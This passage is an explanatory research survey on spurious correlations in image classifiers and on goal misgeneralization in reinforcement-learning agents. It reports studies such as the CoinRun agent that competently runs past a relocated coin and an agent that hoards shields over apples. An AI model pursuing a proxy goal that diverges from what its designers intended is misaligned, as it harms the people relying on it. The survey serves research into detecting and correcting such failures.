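# How the share of counterexamples in training data controls reliance on spurious features, and what this says about the goals agents learn

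## What do a misled image classifier and a misled agent have in common?

Supervised classification is a form of machine learning in which a program learns to sort inputs into classes from examples that people have labeled, such as a photograph with the label "waterbird". An algorithm adjusts the program's parameters (in a neural network, its numerical weights) until its predictions match the labels on most examples. Researchers then measure its accuracy on a test set of inputs not used in training.

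In ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, most pictures labelled "butterfly" also show flowers, and most pictures labelled "tench", a freshwater fish, show a fisherman holding the catch (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022, *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*). A classifier can do well on such pictures by detecting flowers and fishermen. The insect and the fish are core features, meaning properties of the input that determine the label. The flowers and the fisherman are spurious features, which go with the label in most of the training data but do not determine it.

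Such spurious correlations often come from the way people collect data. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) lists several causes, including datasets that contain far more of some combinations of label and surroundings than of others, and datasets so small that several different rules fit them equally well. A classifier that relies on such a correlation becomes less accurate on data where the correlation no longer holds.

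### Waterbirds

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built a dataset called Waterbirds to study the problem under controlled conditions. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to tell waterbirds (seabirds such as gulls and puffins, and waterfowl such as mallards) from landbirds (all other species). The bird is the core feature and the background is the spurious one. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land, while the remaining 5% of each appear on the opposite background. Researchers still use the dataset as a benchmark, for example in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026).

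A group is a set of examples that share both a label and a value of the spurious feature. Waterbirds has four, and *ExMap* (2024) gives their sizes:

| Group | Training images | Share of training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73% | 2,255 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 4% | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1% | 642 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22% | 642 |

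Kirichenko and colleagues list the same four group sizes but match them to the wrong groups, making waterbirds on water the largest. The pairing shown here follows the paper that introduced the dataset, which identifies waterbirds on land as the smallest group, with 56 images.

A counterexample is a training example in which the spurious feature points to the wrong label, such as a puffin in a bamboo forest. Counterexamples are also called bias-conflicting or counter-spurious examples in other papers. Waterbirds has 240 of them among its 4,795 training images, in two groups of 184 and 56 called the minority groups. The minority fraction p, which is the share of training examples that are counterexamples, is therefore 5%. The spurious correlation strength is the share of training examples in which background and label agree. With two classes, it equals 1 − p, which is 95% here.

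A single value of p describes Waterbirds well because the correlation is equally strong in both classes, but in other datasets its strength differs between classes. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits that Sagawa and colleagues also use, the label is hair colour and the spurious feature is gender. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men, who make up about 6% of blond people. Among people who are not blond, men and women are almost equally common. Being a man is therefore strong evidence against blond hair, while being a woman is only weak evidence for it. Researchers report the size of each group because a single fraction would hide this difference.

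Suppose a classifier uses only the background. It labels all 4,555 ordinary images in the Waterbirds training set correctly and all 240 counterexamples incorrectly, for an accuracy of 95%. Someone who looked only at that figure would think the classifier had learned to recognize birds.

The failure shows up in worst-group accuracy, which *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan, 2024) defines as the lowest test accuracy across all the groups. Average accuracy weights each group's accuracy by its share of the data. For the background rule, the average is 0.73 × 1 + 0.04 × 0 + 0.01 × 0 + 0.22 × 1 = 0.95, but worst-group accuracy is zero.

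The test set has a different mix of images from the training set. Half of the test landbirds are on water and half of the test waterbirds are on land, which provides enough unusual images for a reliable measurement. The background rule would be right only half the time on that mix. When Sagawa and colleagues report an average, they weight each group's test accuracy by that group's share of the training data, so the average estimates how well the classifier does on more data of the kind it learned from.

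Real networks can come close to following the background rule. The same researchers further trained ResNet-50, a standard image network already trained on other photographs, on Waterbirds. After one pass through the data, its average accuracy was 93.8% and its worst-group accuracy was 6.7%. With a strong penalty on large weights, the figures were 95.7% and 21.3%. Standard training for 300 passes gave 97.3% and 60.0%, even though by then the network classified every training image correctly, including the counterexamples. Average accuracy barely reflects these differences in worst-group accuracy because waterbirds on land make up so little of the data that misclassifying all of them lowers the average by only 1.2 percentage points.

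All three networks were trained in the ordinary way, by empirical risk minimization (ERM). A loss function ℓ gives each prediction a penalty, larger for worse predictions, and training searches for the parameters θ that minimize the average penalty over the n training examples, (1/n) Σ ℓ(θ; x, y). Every image counts equally, whatever its group, so the 56 waterbirds on land together have about one sixtieth of the weight of the 3,498 landbirds on land.

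Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey to check whether low worst-group accuracy came from the background or from the birds in the smallest group being hard to recognize. A network trained on the usual Waterbirds mix had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on the normal test images and 93.7% on the grey ones, so most of its worst-group errors came from the background. Their 73.8% is well above the 60.0% just quoted for the same architecture and correlation strength. Training settings affect worst-group accuracy a good deal, so comparisons are safest within one experiment.

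### CoinRun

Reinforcement learning works without labels. A program called an agent observes its environment, acts, and receives a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. One run from start to finish is an episode, and the total reward in an episode is the return. Training changes the policy to increase the expected return. In a video game, each episode takes place on a level, which is a particular layout of ground, obstacles and enemies.

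The intended goal is the one the reward's designer has in mind. A proxy goal is a different goal that earns similar reward during training. Goal ambiguity occurs when the training episodes do little or nothing to distinguish the two goals, so the agent cannot tell from the reward which one the designer meant.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, created this situation in CoinRun, a game in which the agent starts at the left of the level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent gets a reward of 10 for the coin and 0 for everything else. In the training levels, the coin is always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and touching it ends the episode. A program generates the levels, so the agent has to learn to run, jump and dodge in new layouts and can't succeed by memorizing a few sequences of moves.

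The intended goal is to reach the coin. "Go to the right-hand end" is a proxy goal that leads to the same place on every training level and earns the same 10 points. When the researchers moved the coin to random places after training, the agent still avoided obstacles well but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent acts competently in a new situation but pursues a proxy goal. They distinguish it from a capability failure, in which the agent gets stuck or dies, and consider it potentially more dangerous because a competent agent with the wrong goal can do more damage than an incompetent one.

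The word "goal" has a weaker meaning here than in everyday speech. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) counts a system's behaviour as consistent with a goal if it performs the corresponding task well; the system need not represent the goal or desire it. On this definition, an observer infers the goal from behaviour, and more than one goal may fit. The CoinRun agent could have been heading for the tall wall at the end of the level or simply moving right. To tell which, Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall. It kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall.

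In a disambiguating episode, pursuing the proxy goal earns less reward than pursuing the intended one. For example, a CoinRun level could place the coin halfway along, on a ledge that a player heading straight for the end would miss. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls such levels "distinguishing levels" and writes α for their share of the training levels. This disambiguating share was zero in the original CoinRun training.

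### How the two problems line up

The two cases can be put side by side, term by term.

| Classifier | Waterbirds | Agent | CoinRun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core feature | The bird | Intended goal | Reach the coin |
| Spurious feature | The background | Proxy goal | Reach the right-hand end |
| Counterexample | A landbird on water or a waterbird on land | Disambiguating episode | A level with the coin away from the end |
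| Minority fraction, p | 5% | Disambiguating share, α | 0% in the original training |
| Worst-group accuracy | Accuracy on the group with the most errors | Return on disambiguating levels | Points earned when the coin is elsewhere |

Shah and colleagues, who named goal misgeneralization, write in an appendix that spurious correlations in image classification "can be viewed as goal misgeneralization". One of their examples is a skin-cancer classifier that was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler; they describe its misgeneralized goal as detecting rulers. Another is a classifier meant to separate wolves from huskies, which detected snow because every wolf in its training pictures stood in snow. Langosco and colleagues, who adopted the term, also note that goal misgeneralization can resemble the failure of supervised models that use unreliable features.

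Shah and colleagues describe training as selecting a function from inputs to outputs, whether the function is a classifier that maps images to labels or an agent that maps observations to actions. Misgeneralization is possible when two functions both score well on the training data but behave differently on the test data. Which one training produces depends on the model's inductive biases, meaning its built-in tendency to learn some patterns more readily than others, and on accidents such as the random starting values of the weights.

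The two standard examples are less alike than the table may suggest, though. The Waterbirds training set included 240 images that contradicted the background rule, yet the network still made errors that the rule would predict. The CoinRun agent had no evidence against going right, so its failure shows what happens when the training data don't distinguish that goal from reaching the coin. This is a weaker result than a failure despite contrary evidence. A fair comparison with Waterbirds would put the coin out of place in about 5% of CoinRun's training levels.

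Another experiment by Shah and colleagues is more like Waterbirds. The agent gained a point for each apple it collected and lost one each time a monster caught it, and it could pick up shields that destroyed monsters on contact. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always around, so shields were useful. In test episodes of 200 steps, the monsters were often gone after the first 25, yet the agent kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Training had contained enough information to tell the two goals apart, since the agent collected some apples and was never rewarded for a shield. Like reliance on a spurious feature, a proxy goal can evidently persist despite some contrary evidence, at least in a small environment designed to produce this failure.

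The last row of the table also needs some care, because a classifier that follows the background gets every counterexample wrong, while an agent that runs to the right will sometimes hit a misplaced coin by accident. Langosco and colleagues therefore worked out how often an agent would touch the coin if it were invisible. A return on disambiguating levels means little without a baseline of this kind.

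Agents may respond to disambiguating episodes in the same way that classifiers respond to counterexamples, but this hypothesis needs to be tested. An obvious reason for doubt is that an agent's actions help determine what experience it learns from, while a classifier's dataset stays fixed. The most direct test is to plot a dose-response curve, which shows how reliance on the spurious feature (or the proxy goal) changes with the share of counterexamples (or disambiguating episodes). If the hypothesis is right, the curves for agents should have much the same shape as those for classifiers.

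If the correspondence is more than a resemblance, some version of each of two repairs developed for classifiers should also work on an agent that runs past the coin. Group reweighting gives examples from small groups more weight in the loss, or samples them more often. Last-layer retraining keeps a trained network's features fixed and refits only its final linear layer, usually on a small balanced set.

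## How does accuracy on the minority group change as counterexamples become more common?

To draw a dose-response curve, researchers train the same kind of network on several versions of a dataset with different shares of counterexamples (the dose), then test every network on the same images. All the networks in this section learned by ordinary training (ERM), without any added method to reduce reliance on spurious features.

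### Waterbirds

Kirichenko and colleagues used three versions of Waterbirds, with 0%, 5% and 50% counterexamples. The 5% version is the usual dataset. They made the 0% version by deleting its 240 counterexamples, and the 50% version by swapping the backgrounds of as few images as possible until background and label agreed in only half of the images. On each version they trained a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. They then repeated the experiment with the background as the label and the bird as the spurious feature.

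| Share of counterexamples | Correlation strength | Worst-group accuracy, naming the bird | Worst-group accuracy, naming the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 38.4% | 36.1% |
| 5% | 95% | 73.8% | 77.4% |
| 50% | 50% | 91.9% | 93.2% |

On the bird task, the first 5 percentage points of counterexamples raised worst-group accuracy by 35.4 points, while the next 45 raised it by only 18.1. The reversed task gave almost the same curve, so the pattern does not depend on a special tendency of networks to rely on backgrounds.

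The version with no counterexamples corresponds to the original CoinRun training. A model that used only the background would have a worst-group accuracy of zero, so the 38.4% means that the bird had some influence on the predictions even without counterexamples.

The table gives one figure per condition, without error ranges, but a separate set of runs in the same paper supports its results. Averaged over five runs, worst-group accuracy was 74.9% with the usual counterexamples and 31.9% without them. Average accuracy fell only from 98.1% to 96.0%.

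Other training choices can matter as much as the share of counterexamples. At the same 5% share, a ResNet-50 that started from random weights reached a worst-group accuracy of 6.9%. Skipping ImageNet pretraining therefore lowered accuracy by 68 points, compared with 43 points for removing the counterexamples. Kirichenko and colleagues also tried eight combinations of learning rate, weight penalty, batch size and image augmentation (random cropping and flipping) on the pretrained network. Seven gave between 66.4% and 76.5%, and the eighth gave 24.1%. Oddly, the eighth used the same settings as those listed for the 73.8% network in the table, except that it trained for 100 passes through the data instead of 50.

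### Dominoes

Two things complicate results on Waterbirds: the dataset is small, and the networks trained on it have usually been pretrained on other photographs. Kirichenko and colleagues removed the second complication by training a smaller network, ResNet-20, from random weights on a set of artificial images called Dominoes. The top half of each image is the spurious feature, a handwritten 0 or 1. The bottom half determines the label and is harder to classify. Depending on the version, it shows a handwritten 7 or 9, a coat or dress, or a car or truck.

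When the two halves always agreed in training, worst-group accuracy was 0% in all three versions, so the networks relied on the easy digit alone. Networks trained with 1% or 5% counterexamples learned the core feature well, judging by their accuracy on the test images. Their accuracy rose further when the researchers blacked out the top half, which suggests the digit was still causing some errors. In Dominoes, much of the change in accuracy happens between 0% and 1% counterexamples.

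### Two datasets called Colored MNIST

Researchers have coloured MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, in different ways to study spurious correlations. Two of the resulting datasets share the name Colored MNIST but pose different problems.

In the ten-colour version, the task is to name the digit. Each digit has its own colour in most training images and some other colour in the rest. The digit predicts the label perfectly, so a network that ignores colour can get every image right. If it relies on colour, it has learned a worse rule than it could have learned from the same data.

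The two-colour version comes from *Invariant Risk Minimization*, a 2019 paper by Martin Arjovsky and colleagues. It has two classes, and some images are deliberately mislabelled, so that colour predicts the training labels better than the digit does. Suppose the digit agrees with the label 75% of the time and the colour 85% of the time. A network that follows colour will make fewer training errors than one that follows the digit, so relying on colour serves the training objective better, even if it is not what the researchers want.

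This difference changes what a dose-response curve would measure. In the ten-colour version, the best rule is the same at every dose, so the curve measures how well the network finds it. In the two-colour version, the digit becomes the better predictor once there are enough counterexamples, so the best rule changes along the curve. All the results below come from versions in which the digit determines the label.

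### Ten colours, four doses

In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) proposed a way to reduce reliance on spurious features and trained plain networks for comparison. Their balanced test set contains every digit in every colour equally often, so the colour still indicates the right digit in one image out of ten. For a second measurement, they removed those images, leaving only the counterexamples.

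The plain network's accuracy on counterexamples was 28.2%, 44.8%, 58.1% and 75.2% when they made up 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 5% of the training data. Its overall accuracy was 35.3%, 50.3%, 62.3% and 77.6%. A network trained on images with no link between digit and colour reached 96.4% overall, so even with 5% counterexamples, the correlation lowered accuracy by almost 19 points.

Two other groups have since repeated the measurement. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Evaluation of Debiasing in Image Classification*, added a training set with 20% counterexamples. Li, Hoogs and Xu (2022), in *Discover and Mitigate Unknown Biases with Debiasing Alternate Networks*, followed the settings of Nam and colleagues and added a variant that colours the background instead of the digit. The table shows accuracy on counterexamples only.

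| Share of counterexamples in training | Nam and colleagues | Lee and colleagues | Li and colleagues, coloured digit | Li and colleagues, coloured background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 28.2% | 27.0% | 7.9% | 2.0% |
| 1% | 44.8% | 44.1% | 18.7% | 5.4% |
| 2% | 58.1% | 63.1% | 39.2% | 21.8% |
| 5% | 75.2% | 79.5% | 71.0% | 55.1% |
| 20% | – | 92.0% | – | – |

The first two columns never differ by more than 5 points. The third is far lower at small doses, even though the experiment should be the same, and nearly catches up at 5%. Part of the spread could come from how researchers choose which version of a network to report. Lee and colleagues chose settings and stopping points using a score that combines accuracy on ordinary images and on counterexamples. They compared this with the usual practice of choosing by average accuracy, across nine training methods, including the plain one. The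 choice mattered most at small doses. At 0.5%, their score raised the methods' mean accuracy on counterexamples from 24.3% to 35.2%, while at 20% it made almost no difference (90.4% against 90.5%).

Overall accuracy is harder to compare between papers, because the test sets weight ordinary images and counterexamples differently. Li and colleagues take a simple average of the accuracies on the two. At the lowest share of counterexamples in training, their network scored 100% on ordinary images and 7.9% on counterexamples, which averages to 54.0%. That is well above the 35.3% that Nam and colleagues report, even though Li and colleagues' network did much worse on counterexamples.

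Accuracy also depends on whether the network will use the spurious feature. Nam and colleagues swapped the roles in Colored MNIST, making colour the label and the digit the spurious feature. With 1% counterexamples, the network scored 99.97% overall, against 100% after training on uncorrelated data. That loss is negligible, whereas the loss on Waterbirds was large whether the label was the bird or the background.

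### More colours and more groups

Kirichenko and colleagues used a third version of the dataset, with five colours and five classes of two digits each. They report a small convolutional network's accuracy on the worst of the 25 combinations of class and colour. It was 0% with either no counterexamples or 0.5% counterexamples, then rose to 40.8% with 5%, 66.0% with 10% and 85.1% with 20%. With no correlation between colour and class, it was 94.5%.

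At 5% counterexamples, this curve is well below the ten-colour one, but the two are hard to compare because accuracy on all counterexamples averages over easy and hard combinations, while worst-group accuracy is accuracy on the hardest one alone. The runs varied most in the middle of the curve, with a standard deviation of 7.2 points at 10% counterexamples.

Real images may contain several misleading features at once. To study this, Li and colleagues built Multi-Color MNIST, in which the left and right halves of the background have separate colours that each correlate with the digit. They kept the share of counterexamples to the right-hand colour at 5%. When they raised the share for the left-hand colour from 0.5% to 5%, accuracy rose from 6.5% to 87.0% on images where only the left colour was misleading, but fell from 98.7% to 91.1% on images where only the right colour was misleading.

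The network seems to have shifted some of its reliance from the left colour to the right one. With 5% counterexamples to only one of the colours, its accuracy on images in which both colours pointed to the wrong digit rose only from 2.0% to 26.0%. The network with a single background colour reached 55.1% with the same share of counterexamples.

### Faces, actions and medical images

In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, only about 1% of training images show blond men. Kirichenko and colleagues obtained a worst-group accuracy of 46.9% with ordinary training on the full dataset and 21.7% after removing the minority groups, while average accuracy was nearly the same (95.3% and 95.2%). Li and colleagues got a worst-group accuracy of 37.9% on the full dataset with a smaller network, ResNet-18. Rare examples therefore help here too, but comparing training with and without them doesn't show how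 quickly accuracy would rise if blond men made up 2%, 5% or 20% of the images.

Lee and colleagues tested more shares of counterexamples on three other sets of photographs, BFFHQ, BAR and Waterbirds. In BFFHQ, the task is to tell young faces from old ones, and gender is the spurious feature. In BAR, the task is to recognize what action people are performing, and the place is the spurious feature. The network was a ResNet-18, pretrained for BAR and started from random weights for the other two. The table again gives accuracy on counterexamples.

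| Share of counterexamples in training | BFFHQ | BAR | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 48.8% | – | 37.2% |
| 1% | 57.3% | 64.8% | 37.9% |
| 2% | 64.3% | – | 47.5% |
| 5% | 80.3% | 82.7% | 55.9% |
| 20% | 92.9% | 90.5% | 69.5% |

BFFHQ and Waterbirds have two classes, so guessing at random would give 50% accuracy. A score below 50% means the spurious feature leads the network to the wrong answer more often than not. Accuracy passed 50% when counterexamples made up between 0.5% and 1% of the training data on BFFHQ, and more than 2% on Waterbirds.

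*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, April 2026) shows how widely results can differ at the same share of counterexamples. To imitate fields such as medicine, where data are scarce, Delzer and Bender built several datasets of 800 training images, each with 16 counterexamples (2%), and trained a ResNet-18 on each from random weights.

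| Task | Spurious feature | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Is the small square dark or bright? | Brightness of the background | 1.8% |
| Is the person smiling? | Opacity of a watermark | 7.3% |
| Does the tissue contain breast cancer? | Colour cast that differs between hospitals | 9.2% |
| Is the person blond? | Gender | 38.2% |

Three of the four networks classified all their training images correctly, including the counterexamples. The smiling network did not. Delzer and Bender also made a version of the hair-colour task that is closer to the original CelebA, in which men made up half of the non-blond people and 2% of the blond people. Worst-group accuracy was 40.6%, not far from the results on the full dataset, even though only eight training images showed blond men.

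Their last dataset, which needed no rearranging, consists of 1,507 microscope images of ovarian follicles that a network must classify as early-stage or growing. Growing follicles are usually larger, but size does not define the stage. About 18% of the images break this pattern, yet worst-group accuracy was only 48.1%. This figure is imprecise because the test set has only about 150 images, but it suggests that a share of counterexamples near 20% is not always enough.

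### Where the curves are steep and where they flatten

Vandenhirtz, Manduchi and colleagues (2023), in *Signal Is Harder to Learn than Bias*, tested six shares of counterexamples on each of two datasets, which helps in judging the shape of the curve. The datasets were ten-colour MNIST and Corrupted CIFAR-10, which contains photographs of ten kinds of object, each kind usually appearing with its own type of image corruption. The researchers generated new training data for each run so that the results would not depend on one selection of counterexamples. The figures are for overall accuracy on a balanced test set.

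| Share of counterexamples in training | Colored MNIST | Corrupted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 43.7% | 22.3% |
| 1% | 59.4% | 28.2% |
| 2% | 73.3% | 34.9% |
| 5% | 85.5% | 46.9% |
| 10% | 91.2% | 57.1% |
| 20% | 94.9% | 67.6% |

On both datasets, each added percentage point of counterexamples raises accuracy most when counterexamples are rarest. On Colored MNIST, raising the share of counterexamples from 0.5% to 1% added 15.7 points of accuracy, while raising it from 10% to 20% added 3.7. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, the same two steps added 6.0 and 10.5 points, but the second step required twenty times as many extra counterexamples.

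On Colored MNIST, each doubling of the share of counterexamples raises accuracy by less than the one before, as accuracy approaches the level that a network reaches without any correlation. The gains do not level off in this way on Corrupted CIFAR-10, where doubling the share from 10% to 20% helped as much as doubling it from 5% to 10%, and more than either of the doublings below 2%. Nam and colleagues obtained 80.0% on their version of this dataset when they trained without the correlation, so accuracy at 20% probably still had plenty of room to improve.

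Some curves rise slowly at first. When Li and colleagues coloured the background of the digits, going from 0.5% to 1% counterexamples raised accuracy on counterexamples by only 3.5 points, and the big gain came between 2% and 5%. The five-colour dataset had a worst-group accuracy of zero at both 0% and 0.5%. Such curves are roughly S-shaped, since the first few counterexamples have little visible effect. In Dominoes, by contrast, 1% already made a large difference. The steep part can therefore begin at quite different shares of counterexamples, depending on the images and on how researchers measure accuracy.

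A network can still use the spurious feature after its accuracy on counterexamples levels off. When counterexamples made up 20% of the training data, Lee and colleagues found that accuracy on ordinary images exceeded accuracy on counterexamples by 5.1 points on BFFHQ, 7.3 on Colored MNIST, 9.1 on BAR and 19.5 on Waterbirds. At 0.5%, the gap was 49.4 points on BFFHQ, 72.9 on Colored MNIST and 54.0 on Waterbirds.

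All these curves are based on few measurements. According to Lee and colleagues, earlier work on reducing reliance on spurious features concentrated on datasets with at most 5% counterexamples. The pretrained network on Waterbirds has no measurements between 5% and 50%, so its accuracy might level off when counterexamples reach 10% or keep rising until they reach 40%. None of the sweeps described here includes a share between 0% and 0.5%, where the first few counterexamples would have their effect, or between 20% and the point where the correlation disappears.

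## Why does a network that has seen counterexamples still rely on the spurious feature?

Networks trained on Waterbirds often rely partly on the background, even though the bird predicts the training labels better. Researchers have two main explanations. The first, slow correction, is that the network learns the spurious feature early, and the few remaining errors then change its weights only slowly. The second, memorization, is that the network fits each counterexample separately, using details peculiar to that image, and so reaches zero training error without learning the core feature well.

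### Slow correction in a two-feature model

A model with only two weights shows where the slowness comes from. Let the label y be +1 or −1. The core feature always equals y, and the spurious feature equals y except in a fraction p of examples, the counterexamples, where it equals −y. The model multiplies the core feature by a weight w_c and the spurious feature by a weight w_s, adds the results to get a score f, and predicts the sign of f. Training minimizes the average logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−yf)), which is small when f has the same sign as y and is far from zero.

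Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the pull on it, meaning how steeply the average loss falls as the weight grows. Each example's contribution to the pull has size e = 1/(1 + exp(yf)), the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. The contribution is positive if the feature agrees with the label and negative if it disagrees.

A small share of counterexamples hardly affects the start of training, when both weights are zero and e is 1/2 for every example. The pull on the core weight is then 1/2, and the pull on the spurious weight is (1 − p)/2 − p/2 = (1 − 2p)/2. With 5% counterexamples, the pull on the spurious weight is 0.45, compared with 0.5 if there were none.

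Now suppose the core weight is still zero and the spurious weight has reached the best value it can have without the core feature, log((1 − p)/p). The model then gives probability 1 − p to the label that the spurious feature indicates, so e is p on ordinary examples and 1 − p on counterexamples. The pull on the spurious weight is (1 − p)p − p(1 − p) = 0, as it must be at the best value. The pull on the core weight is the sum of the same two terms, 2p(1 − p). Counterexamples contribute half of this sum despite being few, because the model's errors on them are larger.

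| Share of counterexamples, p | Initial pull on the spurious weight | Remaining pull on the core weight | Slowdown compared with no correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 20% | 0.3 | 0.32 | 1.6 times |
| 10% | 0.4 | 0.18 | 2.8 times |
| 5% | 0.45 | 0.095 | 5.3 times |
| 1% | 0.49 | 0.020 | 25 times |
| 0.1% | 0.499 | 0.002 | 250 times |
| 0% | 0.5 | 0 | No correction |

The last column is 0.5 divided by the remaining pull. It is only a guide to training time, because the pull changes as soon as the core weight starts to grow.

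This model leaves out a good deal, including why a network would learn the spurious feature first. Its two features are the same size, so the core weight always gets the stronger pull if there are any counterexamples. If both weights started at zero, the model would never misclassify a counterexample. In a real network, the problem arises only if the spurious feature is easier to learn. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, 2026) derives a condition for this. If each feature has a strength, roughly how readily the network picks it up, the network learns the spurious feature faster at first when that feature's strength times (1 − 2p) exceeds the core feature's strength. The same factor, 1 − 2p, appears in the initial pull above. A spurious feature twice as strong as the core feature would have the early advantage whenever counterexamples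 make up less than 25% of the data.

Their proof uses an approximation in which the network's internal features hardly change during training, but they also trained a real network, a ResNet-50, on Waterbirds. They recorded its scores for landbirds on land, using the whole image, the bird alone and the background alone. The scores for the background alone settled much sooner than those for the bird alone.

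The two-weight model is also given its features, whereas a network has to learn to detect birds from pixels. The model cannot memorize individual counterexamples, because nothing distinguishes one from another. With unlimited training, its core weight would grow until the spurious weight hardly mattered. Slow correction alone would therefore cause a possibly very long delay, but not a permanent failure (except at p = 0).

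### A threshold in learning time

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, tested this prediction by training a two-layer network with 100 neurons on artificial data. Every training step used fresh examples, so memorizing old ones would not help. Each input was a string of +1s and −1s. In one configuration, the core feature was the product of ten of these numbers and the spurious feature was the product of four others. Such products, called parities, are much harder to learn when they involve more numbers, because changing any single number flips the answer.

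They measured learning time as the number of epochs (fixed amounts of training) the network needed before its answers had a correlation of 0.95 with the core feature on balanced data, which corresponds to 97.5% accuracy. Learning time hardly depended on the spurious correlation until its strength reached about 0.8, or 20% counterexamples, and then rose sharply. Even at a strength of 0.99, the network eventually learned the core feature perfectly.

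Qiu and colleagues also derived the slowdown for a network in which one part already makes the best use of the spurious feature and the rest has learned nothing. The pull towards the core feature is then 4p(1 − p) times what it would be without the correlation, the same factor as in the two-weight model. This formula is smooth and has no threshold, but the slowdown is slight down to 20% counterexamples and severe below 5%, so the shape of the curve may explain at least part of the apparent threshold. The researchers suggest two further causes. The spurious feature may get the stronger pull at the start only when the correlation is strong enough, and neurons that have learned it may be harder to change when the correlation is very strong.

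A delay matters more when data are limited. When Qiu and colleagues trained on a fixed set of 40,000 strings, strong correlations considerably worsened the network's final performance. Pretrained image networks, however, were highly resistant to strong correlations on Dominoes and Waterbirds, probably because they already have features for recognizing objects and only need to learn to use them. That explanation would fit the very large effect of pretraining that Kirichenko and colleagues found on Waterbirds.

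Networks don't always learn features in the order the two-weight model suggests. When Qiu and colleagues used "staircase" functions, in which learning a simple part makes the next part easier to learn, the network learned the core and spurious features at the same time. A spurious feature almost as complex as the core feature still slowed learning, so the problem isn't limited to very easy shortcuts.

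LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove more about how the delay arises. They study a two-layer network trained on fresh data. The label depends on the core feature, which is whether two input bits differ (their "exclusive or", or XOR), and a third bit is the spurious feature. The weights on both features initially grow at similar percentage rates, but the spurious feature gets a large head start. Once the network uses it to classify most examples confidently, those examples contribute very little to further learning, and the weights on the core feature almost stop growing.

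Their main theorem covers counterexamples so rare that their share shrinks towards zero as the inputs get longer. If the network trains for as long as it would need to learn XOR without the spurious bit, its accuracy approaches 100% on ordinary examples and 0% on counterexamples. In simulations with a larger, fixed share, the spurious weights overshot and then shrank, and several neurons began to learn the core feature after about 500 steps. This agrees with Qiu and colleagues' observation that networks eventually learn the core feature, but there is no full proof yet for the larger, fixed share.

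For a single idealized neuron with a fixed p, LaBonte and Muthukumar calculate that the core weight grows at a rate of 2p(1 − p) × log((1 − p)/p). This is the remaining pull from the two-weight model multiplied by the best spurious weight. The rate is 0.28 at 5% counterexamples, 0.091 at 1% and 0.014 at 0.1%. From 5% to 0.1%, it falls by a factor of 20, while the pull alone falls by a factor of 48. The rate falls less because a strong spurious correlation makes the neuron's outgoing weight large, which makes its core weight grow faster. The two-weight model may therefore exaggerate how much learning slows when counterexamples are very rare.

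### Memorizing the exceptions

Slow correction cannot fully explain why a network still relies on the spurious feature once it classifies every training image correctly. Sagawa's fully trained ResNet-50 had reached that point on Waterbirds, as had most of Delzer and Bender's networks, yet they all did poorly on new counterexamples. When the training loss is close to zero, its gradients are also close to zero, so they barely change the weights. The networks must have fitted the training counterexamples in a way that did not generalize to new ones.

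In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (2020), a follow-up to the Waterbirds paper, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues used a simulation to find out when this happens. They generated 3,000 training points with a majority fraction of 0.9, so the spurious attribute agreed with the label in 2,700 points and disagreed in 300. Each point consists of 100 core features and 100 spurious features. The core features are drawn from a normal distribution centred on the label (+1 or −1) with variance 100, and the spurious features from one centred on the spurious attribute with variance 1. The ratio of the two variances, here 100, is called the spurious-core information ratio. A high ratio means the spurious features indicate their attribute more clearly than the core features indicate the label.

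The models were random-feature models, whose size is easy to vary. These multiply the input by a fixed random matrix, set negative results to zero, and fit a logistic regression to the m resulting numbers. Only the logistic regression is trained, and a larger m gives it more ways to fit the training data. These results do not come from ordinary training, because the loss gave each of the four groups the same total weight.

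The lowest worst-group test error was 28.5%, from a model too small to fit all the training points. Very large models fitted every point, but their worst-group error levelled off at around 55%, worse than guessing, even though their average error was lower than that of the small models. When the researchers replaced the spurious features with uninformative noise, large models no longer did worse on the worst group. When the groups were balanced, with a majority fraction of 0.5, the large models had a lower worst-group error than any small one. Lowering the information ratio far enough had a similar effect.

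Sagawa and colleagues explain this by counting the points that a model would have to memorize. Suppose a model averages the 100 core numbers and predicts the label from the sign of the average. The average has a standard deviation of 1 around the true label, so its sign is wrong about 16% of the time, and the model would have to memorize roughly 480 of the 3,000 points to fit them all. Averaging the spurious numbers reveals the spurious attribute almost without error, so a model that relies on them would only have to memorize the 300 counterexamples. With balanced groups there would be 1,500 counterexamples, and a model that used the core features would have far fewer points to memorize. On this rough count, the two strategies require the same amount of memorization when counterexamples make up about 16% of the data. A real model can mix the two, so we shouldn't expect an abrupt change at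 that point.

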